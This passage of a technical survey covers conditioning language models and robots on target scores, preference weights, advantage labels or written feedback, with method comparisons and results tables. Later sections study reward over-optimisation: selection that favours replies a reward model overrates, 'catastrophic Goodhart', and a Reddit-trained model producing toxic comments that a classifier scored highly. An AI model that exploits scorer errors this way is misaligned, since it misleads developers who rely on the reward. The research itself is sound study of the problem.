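Training one model with PPO took about 300 hours. Multi-objective RLHF trained a model for each of five weight settings, about 1,500 hours in total, and Rewarded Soups trained one for each of two rewards, about 600 hours. A sixth weight setting would require about 300 more hours for multi-objective RLHF, but no further training for Rewarded Soups or *Rewards-in-Context*. A third reward would require Rewarded Soups to train another model, while *Rewards-in-Context* would need only one more number in each prompt and the scoring that produces it.

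The method also worked with smaller models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, though the largest did best. Yang and colleagues also applied it to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They put two scores in the prompt, one for beauty and one for how small a file the image would compress to. Putting more weight on beauty led to richer detail and larger files. The image experiment required only the offline stage.

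### Which parts of the method matter

Most of the improvement came from the offline stage, which produced a good front on its own. Yang and colleagues left out the online rounds for humour and helpfulness in the assistant task and for one of the summary pairs. For the other two pairs, the online rounds moved the front further out. Most of that further gain came from training on the new replies without the rejection rule, and rejection added little. Mixing in original data made no clear difference to the scores, although it may keep the model from drifting too far during the online rounds.

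Targets from the mappings with p = 2 and p = ∞ gave very similar fronts, both better than the front from the linear mapping. All the mappings used the same trained model, so the linear one probably did worse because its targets were lower. The similarity of the other two fronts suggests that the exact shape of the assumed front is unimportant as long as the targets are high.

The method failed when the two rewards were positively correlated. Yang and colleagues tested two reward models trained on almost the same data, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and then the length and reading difficulty of summaries, which had a correlation of 0.35. Changing the weights did not produce a clear front in either case. They suspect that the model learned the correlation, followed one score and ignored the other. The mapping may have made this worse, because it turns unequal weights into a high target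 for one reward and a lower target for the other, and correlated rewards seldom take such values together. Developers are likely to run into this problem as they add rewards, since many measures of a good reply overlap.

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raises other objections. A developer who switches to a new language model has to repeat the training, and users can adjust only the rewards that the developer chose beforehand. The paper also calls the step from weights to scores complicated. The formulas take only a few lines of code, but someone still has to choose a range and a shape of front for them. *MetaAligner* replaces the scores with written descriptions of the desired qualities, which a second model uses to improve a finished reply.

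## 2024 to 2026: asking for a trade-off or an improvement instead of a score

*Rewards-in-Context* lets users choose preference weights, but a formula turns the weights into target scores before the language model sees them. In 2024, researchers began to put the weights themselves into the prompt, as in "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The term "reward-vector prompt" covers both methods, and the prompts look similar, but weights specify how much each quality matters relative to the other rather than the score the response should get on each.

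### Target scores and preference weights

A target score says what result the user wants. Preference weights say what the reply should maximise, usually the weighted sum

R = w1 × r1 + w2 × r2

where r1 and r2 are the reply's two rewards. Among the four replies about the wasps' nest, targets of 0.5 and 0.4 request the rambling one, because it earned exactly those scores. No positive weights would ever select it, because it is not on the Pareto front.

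Target scores and weights also need different training data. A program can label any past reply with the scores it earned, but it can't label a single reply with weights, because whether the reply suits weights of 0.8 and 0.2 depends on what else the model could have written. Training on weights therefore requires a comparison between replies, or a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises R. The use of target scores comes directly from return-conditioned training. The use of weights in the prompt also draws on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one policy takes the weights as an input and learns to maximise the corresponding sum.

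Weights avoid the problem of setting a target that the model may be unable to reach, because any set of weights has a best available reply. They also still work if the reward scale shifts, since adding ten to every helpfulness score doesn't change which reply has the highest R. Multiplying those scores by ten, however, has the same effect as multiplying the helpfulness weight by ten, so the rewards must be on comparable scales.

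In return, the user gives up some choices. For example, no weights can select the outcome (4, 4) when the alternatives are (10, 0) and (0, 10). *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) addresses this limit of fixed weights by adjusting them during training. Users may also be unable to state their weights, and *Spectral Souping* (2026) notes that it is difficult to estimate them while training a model to follow them.

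*Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) combines the two approaches. As Yang and colleagues describe it in *MetaAligner*, its objective is a sum in which each reward the user wants to control contributes −λ × |target − reward| and every other reward contributes its own value. Suppose a user in the wasps' nest example sets a harmlessness target of 1.8, sets no target for helpfulness, and weights the two equally. If λ is 1, the instructions with protective clothing have the highest total, 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, although they miss the target. If λ is 2, their total falls to −0.4, and "Call a pest controller", which meets the target exactly, has the highest total at −0.3.

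### Directional Preference Alignment

RLHF tends to make replies longer as it makes them more helpful. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced Directional Preference Alignment to give users control over this. The user writes a preference direction such as (0.8, −0.6) in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The first number weights helpfulness and the second weights verbosity, so the minus sign favours shorter replies. The weights are scaled so that their squares sum to 1, as in 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This doesn't limit the preferences users can express, because doubling both weights would double the combined reward R for every reply and leave the ranking unchanged.

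The reward model is a version of Mistral-7B, an open language model, with ten outputs. Its training data came from two datasets. In HelpSteer, people had rated 37,000 replies on five attributes, and in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had rated four replies to each of 64,000 prompts on five others. Wang and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100 and trained the model to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and these ratings. Unlike the usual loss on pairs of replies, this loss fixes the scale of the scores. Helpfulness is the average of four UltraFeedback attributes, and verbosity is one of the HelpSteer attributes.

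The language model then trains in repeated rounds:

1. For each question, the program draws five directions between (1, 0), which counts only helpfulness, and (0.71, −0.71), which penalises verbosity as strongly as it rewards helpfulness.
2. The current model writes 16 replies for each direction, with the direction in its prompt.
3. The reward model scores the replies, and the program keeps the one with the highest R for that direction.
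4. A fresh copy of the original fine-tuned model trains on the winning replies, each preceded by its direction and question. The next round uses the other half of the questions.

The choice of direction decides which reply becomes the training target. Take two invented replies to a request for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Verbosity | R for (1, 0) | R for (0.8, −0.6) |
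|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene-by-scene summary | 70 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| One-paragraph summary | 60 | 35 | 60 | 27 |

The model trains on the long summary for the direction (1, 0) and on the short one for (0.8, −0.6). The choice switches at about (0.93, −0.37), where the long summary's 10 extra points of helpfulness offset its 25 extra points of verbosity. A model trained on target scores would instead learn from both summaries, with the long one labelled 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and the short one labelled 60 and 35.

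Keeping the best of 16 replies selects much more strongly than conditioning on a high mark. In the example with three kinds of reply, the base model wrote an excellent reply one time in ten. If the reward model always scores excellent replies highest, the best of 16 is excellent with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81, compared with 0.33 after conditioning on "high".

The original model could not follow directions, so Wang and colleagues used target scores to get varied replies for the first round. They trained a SteerLM model, which takes such scores as input, and had it write 80 replies to each question for different combinations of scores. Each of the four rounds took about 60 GPU hours and included some of the original UltraFeedback replies to limit forgetting.

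To test the result, they averaged the two rewards over 2,000 prompts for each of ten directions. From the first round on, the new model's front lay beyond the results of the original model, SteerLM and a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Each further round moved the front outwards.

The comparison with SteerLM does not isolate the effect of replacing scores with weights, because SteerLM had no rounds of selection. Wang and colleagues also asked SteerLM for the highest helpfulness score recorded at each of five verbosity levels, which may be unreachable for many questions. They give the example of a very helpful but very short summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, and say such a request could lead SteerLM to produce uncontrolled replies.

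The reward model that graded this test had also selected the training data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares replies to 805 prompts with reference answers, the new model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo's preferences differ from those of their reward model.

Directional Preference Alignment avoids requests for impossible scores, but it needs good replies among those it samples. If none of the 16 replies is both short and useful, the program still trains on the best of them.

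### ParetoHqD and the shape of a preference

In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also represent a preference as a direction, but with a different geometry. They object that two very different replies can have the same weighted sum of rewards, so a model trained on both may receive conflicting examples. They also criticise the mapping in *Rewards-in-Context* for requesting the maximum for every reward whose weight is at least average, whatever the exact weight.

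Their direction is a ray that starts at the ideal point, where every reward is at its maximum, and passes through the point given by the linear rule from *Rewards-in-Context*. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the ray runs from (1, 1) through (0.7, 0.3). A reply on this ray falls short of the ideal by 0.3 on the first reward for every 0.7 on the second.

The linear rule set the target scores in *Rewards-in-Context* and did poorly. Here it sets only the angle of the ray, and the training replies come from where the ray passes close to the Pareto front. Equal weights can now select the outcome (4, 4), because the ray from (10, 10) through (5, 5) continues to that point. A reward with a weight of zero can take any value along the ray, so the user no longer asks for a bad score on that reward.

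Gu and colleagues select replies on the Pareto front of an existing dataset. If there are too few, they add the front of the remaining replies, and repeat this until they have enough. For each preference, they then train a separate model on the 100 selected replies nearest to that preference's ray. In a second stage, three of these models, two with extreme preferences and one with a balanced preference, write replies to 10,000 prompts. Each model is then trained further on the 50 suitable replies nearest to its ray.

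*ParetoHqD* puts nothing about the preference in the prompt, so it needs one model per preference. The table shows the results for helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama-2 7B. Gu and colleagues count a reply as collapsed if it repeats a short phrase more than three times or has fewer than five words.

| Method | Preferences tested | Collapsed replies | GPU hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
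| Multi-objective RLHF | 5 | 35.4% | 2,273 | 0.378 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 31.3% | 924 | 0.361 |
| *Rewards-in-Context* | 11 | 41.9% | 132 | 0.633 |
| *ParetoHqD* | 11 | 7.0% | 56 | 0.753 |

*ParetoHqD* had the largest hypervolume and used 42 per cent as much computation as *Rewards-in-Context*. Adding another preference takes only about half a GPU hour, but it also adds another model to store and manage.

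Gu and colleagues attribute the collapsed replies to linear weights, but their further test suggests that the training data was mainly responsible. After ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset, 35.7 per cent of replies were collapsed. Training on a small set chosen by weighted sum reduced this to 6.7 per cent, and choosing the set by direction reduced it only slightly further, to 6.1 per cent. Choosing by direction made a clearer difference to variety. When they built a dataset whose front curved inwards, only selection by direction found training examples in the curved part.

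### Weights in the prompt during online training

Directional Preference Alignment discards 15 of every 16 replies. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, train on the losing reply as well. Their method, MO-ODPO, draws random weights that add up to one, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them before the question. The current model produces two replies, and the reward models score them without seeing the weights. The reply with the higher weighted sum becomes y+ and the other y−. Training then minimises

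−log σ(β log [p(y+) / p0(y+)] − β log [p(y−) / p0(y−)])

where p is the model in training, p0 is the original model, and both receive the question and the weights. This is the loss for training a reward model on pairs, with the log ratio between the new and original models in place of the score. It raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. If the weights change so that the other reply wins, the same pair pushes the model in the opposite direction.

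Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on dialogue and summarisation, using two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and 11 settings of the weights. On both tasks, its front lay beyond those of Rewarded Soups, *Rewards-in-Context* and a reinforcement learning method with weights in the prompt. It did not entirely dominate a version of Rewarded Soups whose separate models were also trained with online DPO. That version reached the highest scores on each single reward, but Gupta and colleagues judged its trade-offs worse than MO-ODPO's.

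With similar amounts of computation, *Rewards-in-Context* quickly produced a wide front and then stopped improving. MO-ODPO began with a narrow front at higher rewards and widened it with further training. This is consistent with how they train, since *Rewards-in-Context* imitates replies with given scores and MO-ODPO learns to prefer better replies, but the two methods also generated their new data differently.

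Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared 1,000 replies per method as a check on the reward models. A method won only if its reply was better on one quality and at least as good on the other, and if the result was the same when the replies were shown in the opposite order. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 per cent higher than the other methods'. One prompt was the question about a fake identity that also appeared in *Rewards-in-Context*. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, MO-ODPO advised against the plan and listed the risks, while the reinforcement learning method suggested a fake résumé.

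Coverage now depends on the weights used in training. Gupta and colleagues drew these from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α favours extreme weights when it is below 1 and balanced ones when it is above 1. On dialogue, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summarisation, a high α produced a model that wrote nearly the same kind of summary for all weights. The best values were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summarisation, so developers have to tune the distribution for each task.

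*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) chooses the training weights with an adversarial distribution. It states them in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and rewards the model with the weighted sum. Like MO-ODPO, it avoids impossible targets this way, but the model can still ignore the weights. Gupta and colleagues say that weights can guide the outcome but not guarantee it.

### Advantage labels for robots

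A user may simply want a better result than usual. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues conditioned on the advantage, which is how much better an action does than expected. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied the idea to a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its method, RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*), reduces the advantage to a line of text in the model's input, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

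To calculate the label, a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot finishes the task. Each step costs 1 point, and failure costs a large fixed amount. The advantage of what the robot did over the next N steps is

rewards over N steps + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

Suppose the network predicts that a robot making coffee needs 100 more steps, a value of −100. Fifty steps later, it predicts 30 more. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, because the robot has saved 20 steps. If the robot instead spills the coffee beans and the prediction rises to 120 more steps, the advantage is −70. Advantages above a threshold set for each task get the positive label.

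The robot starts with human demonstrations and then collects its own attempts, which people mark as successes or failures. An operator can take over to correct a mistake, and these corrections always count as positive. Both networks then train on all the data for the task, and the process can repeat. When the robot performs the task, its input contains "Advantage: positive".

In theory, conditioning on a positive label gives a policy at least as good as the one that produced the data, provided the chance of a positive label rises with an action's true advantage. A target return has no such guarantee. In the example of the gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise loses 10, the recorded agent averaged −1.5, and a target return of 10 lowered this to −8. Correct labels with a threshold of zero would lead to the safe action every time, because its true advantage is 6.5 and the gamble's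 is −6.5.

Labels based on actual payoffs can still reward luck, as Kumar and colleagues' labels did. In this game, the 50 winning gambles would be labeled positive, along with the 500 safe actions. The policy would then gamble one time in eleven and average about 3.8, which is much better than −8 but below the possible 5. RECAP's value network averages over chance later in the task, but the formula still uses what actually happened during the N steps.

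During training, the program sometimes leaves the label out, so the model learns to act both with and without it. This allows a stronger form of conditioning:

new p(action) is proportional to p(action) × [p(action | positive) / p(action)]^β

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the action's chance of a positive label. Setting β to 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and setting it to 2 squares these chances, as two online rounds did in the three-reply example. Large values of β can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so Amin and colleagues mainly used β = 1 and used the threshold to control the strictness.

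They tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. After the model learned from its own attempts, it completed more than twice as many tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and failures fell by about half. Success rates reached 90 per cent or more on every task except varied laundry. On a strict T-shirt task, where the collar had to face up, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections.

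These gains come partly from new data. A fairer test of the label compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression and PPO, using the same robot data for all three. RECAP had by far the highest throughput on T-shirts and shorts. Weighted regression succeeded at a reasonable rate but moved slowly, and PPO needed such small updates to stay stable that it improved little. However, the regression model had not seen advantage labels in pretraining, so its starting point was different.

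RECAP doesn't require guessing an achievable return, and each round updates what counts as an improvement. But people still have to judge the attempts and reset the scene, and the robot explores mostly through random variation and human corrections. If no attempt contains a better way to fold a shirt, the robot can't learn one from the positive label. The user also has only two commands and can't use either to request a particular speed.

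### Verbal feedback as the condition

Reducing feedback to a single number can lose the reason for the score. For example, "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos" might both become 0.8. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore put the comment where earlier methods put the score, and call the resulting model a feedback-conditional policy.

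In the offline stage, a model answers a set of prompts and a person or another model comments on each answer. During training, the comment appears before the prompt, between special markers, and the model learns to predict the answer. To use the model, someone writes the comment they want the answer to receive, such as that the code is correct, efficient and compact. In the online rounds, the model answers with positive comments in its input, receives new comments on those answers and trains on the new comments, which is a form of hindsight relabelling that uses sentences instead of returns.

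The calculation is also the same as before, with the comment in place of the score in Bayes' rule. Luo and colleagues work out a special case in which every right answer gets the comment "correct" and no wrong answer does. Conditioning on "correct" removes all the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. The model then achieves the maximum reward without collapsing to a single answer, if the original model sometimes answers correctly.

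Comments keep detail that a single score loses, and they do not require a common scale for tasks as different as mathematics and games. Entirely positive comments can be rare in the data, but a model that has seen "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" may still be able to follow a request for code that is both correct and fast. Luo and colleagues compare this to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after learning about bananas and surfing separately. Bayes' rule does not guarantee this result, because it does not apply to a comment that no answer in the data could have earned.

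In pilot experiments, the method matched or surpassed filtering and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. It didn't need to convert comments into scores, but it still needed a source of comments for every answer. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on comments may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

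## Chance, scorer error and long conversations in language models

In control tasks, return conditioning can credit an action for a lucky outcome, and it often fails to combine good parts of different episodes. Language models are trained with the same method, but most of those described so far write a single reply and then receive a score, so both problems are much less likely to arise.

### When one reply is the whole episode

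Suppose a reward model always gives the same score to a given question and reply. In Bayes' rule, the factor p(score | input, output) is then 1 for that score and 0 for every other. Conditioning on a score of 2.0 removes every reply with a different score. Unlike the action in the earlier gamble, which could win or lose, each reply has only one possible result. A model that has learned its data perfectly therefore achieves any target score that appears in the data. This is consistent with Brandfonbrener's bound, whose measure of surprise, ε, is zero in this case.

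Treating each token as a separate action does not change this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

Stitching needs two episodes that pass through the same state, as the delivery robot's two trips did at the bridge. Two replies that begin differently never reach the same state, because the state includes every word written so far. In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) therefore expected that return conditioning and value-based learning would perform about equally well on dialogue replies.

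*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of film reviews in which most positive reviews begin with "The movie was" and most negative ones with "The movie wasn't", but the most positive of all also begin with "The movie wasn't". A method that rates each word by the average score of the texts containing it will choose "was" and miss the best reviews. Conditioning on the top score avoids this problem because every review with that score begins with "wasn't", but the data must contain enough such reviews. This need for coverage remains a problem even in a tree, and Sodhi and colleagues note that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

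The argument also assumes that the score depends only on things the model can see. Sodhi and colleagues' experiment does not quite meet this condition. They trained small models to suggest replies to customer-service agents, and a suggestion scored 1 if an automatic measure found it close enough to what the human agent wrote, and 0 otherwise. The model could not see the agent's reply, so the score depended partly on chance. A sensible suggestion could score 0 because the agent happened to write something else.

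The table shows the percentage of suggestions that passed. The two trained methods used either 20 or 80 per cent of the available data.

| Dataset | Base model | Filtered, 20% | Return-conditioned, 20% | Filtered, 80% | Return-conditioned, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail support | 27.6 | 28.1 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 32.1 |
| Hotels, trains and restaurants | 13.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| Cinema tickets | 44.6 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 46.0 |

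Return conditioning outperformed filtering on all three datasets when data were scarce, and the two performed similarly when data were plentiful. To compare return conditioning with a value-based method, Sodhi and colleagues had each model choose among replies written by the base model. On cinema tickets, the return-conditioned and value-based models scored almost the same, at 44.2 and 43.9 per cent. On retail support, the value-based model scored higher, 28.5 to 25.7. The evidence for their hypothesis is therefore mixed.

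Human raters bring in chance more directly, because they disagree. Snell and colleagues trained models to write Reddit comments, with a reward of 10 for a comment that readers voted up and 0 for one they did not. In a second version, a classifier's prediction replaced the real votes as the training reward. The same classifier graded the results of both versions:

| Method | Trained on real votes | Trained on predicted votes |
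|---|---|---|
| Value-based (ILQL) | 9.83 | 10.0 |
| Single-step values | 6.23 | 10.0 |
| Filtering | 7.06 | 7.86 |
| Imitation of all comments | 4.87 | 4.87 |

Using real votes instead of predicted ones lowered the score of filtering by 0.8 points. But even with predicted votes, which removed the effect of chance, filtering scored 2.1 points below the 10 it should reach in theory. Imperfect imitation therefore lowered the score more than noisy votes did. Noise hurt the single-step method most, and that method learns values without dynamic programming, so learning values is not enough to protect against noise.

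### Scorer error in place of luck

A reward model that gives consistent scores can still be wrong. Suppose the score of a reply is the sum of its quality and an error:

score = quality + error

Suppose also that quality and error are independent, and that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.5 for error. A user asks for a score of 3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the average quality of replies with a given score:

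expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The user receives replies that score 3, as requested, but their average quality is only 3 × 1 / 1.5 = 2. The other point is scorer error.

The reward model's error has the same effect as luck in the gamble. Selecting for high scores favours replies that the reward model overrates, and more data of the same kind again does not help. An agent who gambles again soon loses money, but an overrated reply gets the same high score every time. The obtained score matches the target perfectly, and the shortfall in quality shows up only when a different judge evaluates the reply.

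Paster's group dealt with luck by replacing each return with an expected return. Here, the same method would make the labels more accurate by changing 3 to 2 and 6 to 4, but the model would still learn to write the same replies.

Relabelling does help if the scorer judges some kinds of reply less accurately than others. Suppose half the replies are short and factual, with an error variance of 0.1, and half are long and persuasive, with an error variance of 2. Both kinds have the same distribution of quality. About 89 per cent of the replies that score 3 are persuasive, and their average quality is 1. The factual replies with that score have an average quality of about 2.7, but they are rare because few factual replies are overestimated by so much. A model conditioned on a score of 3 will therefore mostly write persuasive replies, much as an agent asked for a return of 10 will gamble. Labelling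 each reply with its expected quality, given its score and kind, would correct this, but someone would first have to measure the scorer's accuracy on each kind.

Averaging several scorers also reduces the error if they make different mistakes. With two independent scorers like the original, the error variance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and an average score of 3 corresponds to an expected quality of 2.4.

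### When large errors are not rare enough

With these normally distributed errors, asking for a higher score always yields better replies, even though a third of every increase in score is error. This depends on large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that one reply in 1,000 triggers a scorer fault that adds 6 points, with everything else as in the first example.

| Score requested | Expected quality without the fault | Expected quality with the fault |
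|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.02 |

At a score of 3, the fault hardly matters because ordinary good replies are far more common. At 6, a mediocre reply with the fault is about 160 times as common as one that reached that score in the usual way. The best target is somewhere between the two, but a user who sees only the scores cannot tell where.

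A fault of fixed size affects only a certain range of scores. If errors have heavy tails, there are faults of every size, and raising the target does not avoid them. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, usually one of them is huge rather than both being fairly large.

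Kwa and colleagues prove two results about conditioning on a score above a threshold t, where quality and error are independent:

- If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, and the tail of quality is much lighter, the average quality of the selected replies returns to the average of all replies as t rises.
- If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential, and there is no upper limit on quality, the average quality of the selected replies rises without limit.

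They call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The user gets ever higher scores but no improvement over a model without a target.

To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences also found no extreme scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and was so improbable that a model would have to move very far from its normal behaviour to write it.

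These measurements are of scores, not errors, although a light-tailed score makes heavy-tailed error unlikely. They cover two reward models from before mid-2024, and rewards from other sources can behave differently. For example, Kwa and colleagues mention profits from share trading, which are known to have heavy tails.

Independence is the weaker assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The scorer judges replies perfectly unless their quality lies between −1 and 1, where it makes normal errors with variance 4. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet among replies that score 5 or more, those with quality between −1 and 1 outnumber those with quality of at least 5 by more than 10,000 to one. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality approaches 0 as the threshold rises. Working through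 their example gives a limit of 1 instead, because replies with quality near 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold. With either limit, requesting higher scores stops producing better replies.

### Comparison with over-optimisation in reinforcement learning

Researchers have measured this effect more closely in reinforcement learning, where they call it over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges and called its score the gold reward. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either with PPO or by generating n replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves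 fitted the results:

best of n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a / (2b), and selection beyond that point makes the replies worse. Independent normal error cannot explain the fall, since it implies that quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have another distribution or other effects are involved. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, so they suspect that error depends on quality. Text that exploits the proxy may have features that make it worse.

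Gao and colleagues did not test return conditioning, but they tested choosing the best of n replies, which is closely related. Conditioning on the top fraction q of replies moves the model a KL divergence of log(1/q) from its starting point. The divergence is 1.6 for the top fifth, as in Quark's first round with five bands, and 6.9 for the top reply in 1,000. Gao and colleagues' largest test kept the best of 60,000 replies, a divergence of about 10. A single round of conditioning on an ordinary target is therefore a mild form of selection. It also learns only from existing replies, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new text and can find the scorer's mistakes. Online rounds of conditioning narrow this difference. It is reasonable to expect the same rise and fall with return conditioning, but this is an inference.

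A newer result links the useful amount of selection to the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the qualities of replies are independent and follow a bell curve. They prove that the average improvement over the base model is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The limit holds for any way of using the comparisons, so within their model it also covers return conditioning. If pM is 1,000, the second term in the minimum is about 7.6, which corresponds to one reply in 2,000. Asking for a rarer score than that does not raise the limit on quality.

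More comparisons help only slowly. If p is left out, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by 12 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the form of this law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. These experiments used best-of-n selection and a direct reweighting of the base model, so they do not test how well a trained model follows a score in its prompt.

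### Judgements from a second scorer

Scorer error becomes visible only when a different judge examines the replies. Yang and colleagues did not use one in their main tests of *Rewards-in-Context*.

Lu and colleagues also had people judge Quark's text. Raters found it less toxic than the original GPT-2's in 21 per cent of comparisons and more toxic in 7 per cent. When the aim was positive text, they found Quark's more positive than GPT-2's in 58 per cent of comparisons and less positive in 4 per cent. Raters also put Quark ahead of PPO, by 16 to 6 per cent when the aim was positive text and by 37 to 21 per cent when it was negative text. The classifier had ranked the two methods in the same order.

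Sodhi and colleagues had people rate replies to 100 customer-service conversations on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Method | Similar to the human agent's reply | Relevant to the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.98 | 2.62 |
| Filtered | 2.27 | 2.78 |
| Return-conditioned | 2.36 | 2.85 |

Both methods' improvements over the base model were statistically significant. Sodhi and colleagues do not report a significance test between the two methods, whose ratings are close. Automatic measures that were not used in the reward also improved. On retail support, BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the human reply, rose from 0.135 to 0.155 with return conditioning.

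Scorer error therefore doesn't fully explain the gains in these two studies. But the raters saw only text written for the highest target, so their judgements cannot show whether a lower target would have given better replies. A second judge can also overlook what the first overlooked, as Hu and colleagues' raters did when they ignored truthfulness.

Snell and colleagues' value-based models show that a single score can hide toxic output. When they trained a model to win votes on Reddit, it scored 9.83 out of 10 on the vote classifier. A separate toxicity filter, which gives 0 to harmless comments and −5 to moderately toxic ones, gave it an average of −5.00 with no measurable variation. The model had apparently learned to produce a kind of comment that the classifier rated highly and the filter always flagged.

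### Conversations with many turns

In a longer conversation, the other speaker reintroduces chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* lists conversation, along with driving, as a realistic task with random outcomes. Suppose a support assistant can either guess at a repair immediately, which works one time in ten and otherwise makes the customer leave, or ask two questions first, which leads to the right repair nine times in ten but takes longer. If faster solutions score higher, all the top scores in the records come from lucky guesses, and a model conditioned on a top score will guess. A perfectly accurate scorer would not prevent this, because the randomness lies in the customer's problem. Tools also introduce chance when a search or a program returns something the model could not predict.

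It can also be useful to combine good parts of different conversations. One assistant may find the fault quickly but suggest the wrong repair, while another asks clumsy questions but knows the right repair once it has found the fault. The two transcripts never become identical, so they still technically belong to a tree whose branches never rejoin. A value-based method can combine them only if its network treats the two situations as similar. Return conditioning has a further problem because the first conversation is labelled with a low score from its opening line onwards.

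Snell and colleagues built their value-based method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), for such tasks. It adds two outputs to a language model, which estimate the values behind the advantage: Q for each possible token and V for the text so far. Training moves Q towards the next reward plus the next V, which averages over the different answers a user might give. It moves V towards the higher values of Q among the tokens in the data. To generate text, the method adjusts an ordinary fine-tuned model:

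new p(token) is proportional to p(token) × exp(β × (Q − V))

A token becomes more likely if it leads to a better result than usual, and β sets how strong the adjustment is. Training takes about twice as long as with simpler supervised methods.

The main test was a game in which the model asks questions about a picture it cannot see. It loses a point for each turn until its partner's answers identify the picture, so scores closer to zero are better. Snell and colleagues then added a version with a 2-point penalty whenever the partner answered "yes" or "no", and a stricter version that also penalised other uninformative answers.

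| Method | Original game | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Decision transformer | – | −6.70 | – |
| Filtering | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Imitation of all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

In the original game, the recorded dialogues were nearly optimal and all the methods performed about equally well. With the yes/no penalty, most recorded dialogues were poor examples, and ILQL did best. The decision transformer achieved nearly four fifths of ILQL's improvement over plain imitation and did better than filtering. It was harder to tune than ILQL, and its scores varied more than twice as much between settings.

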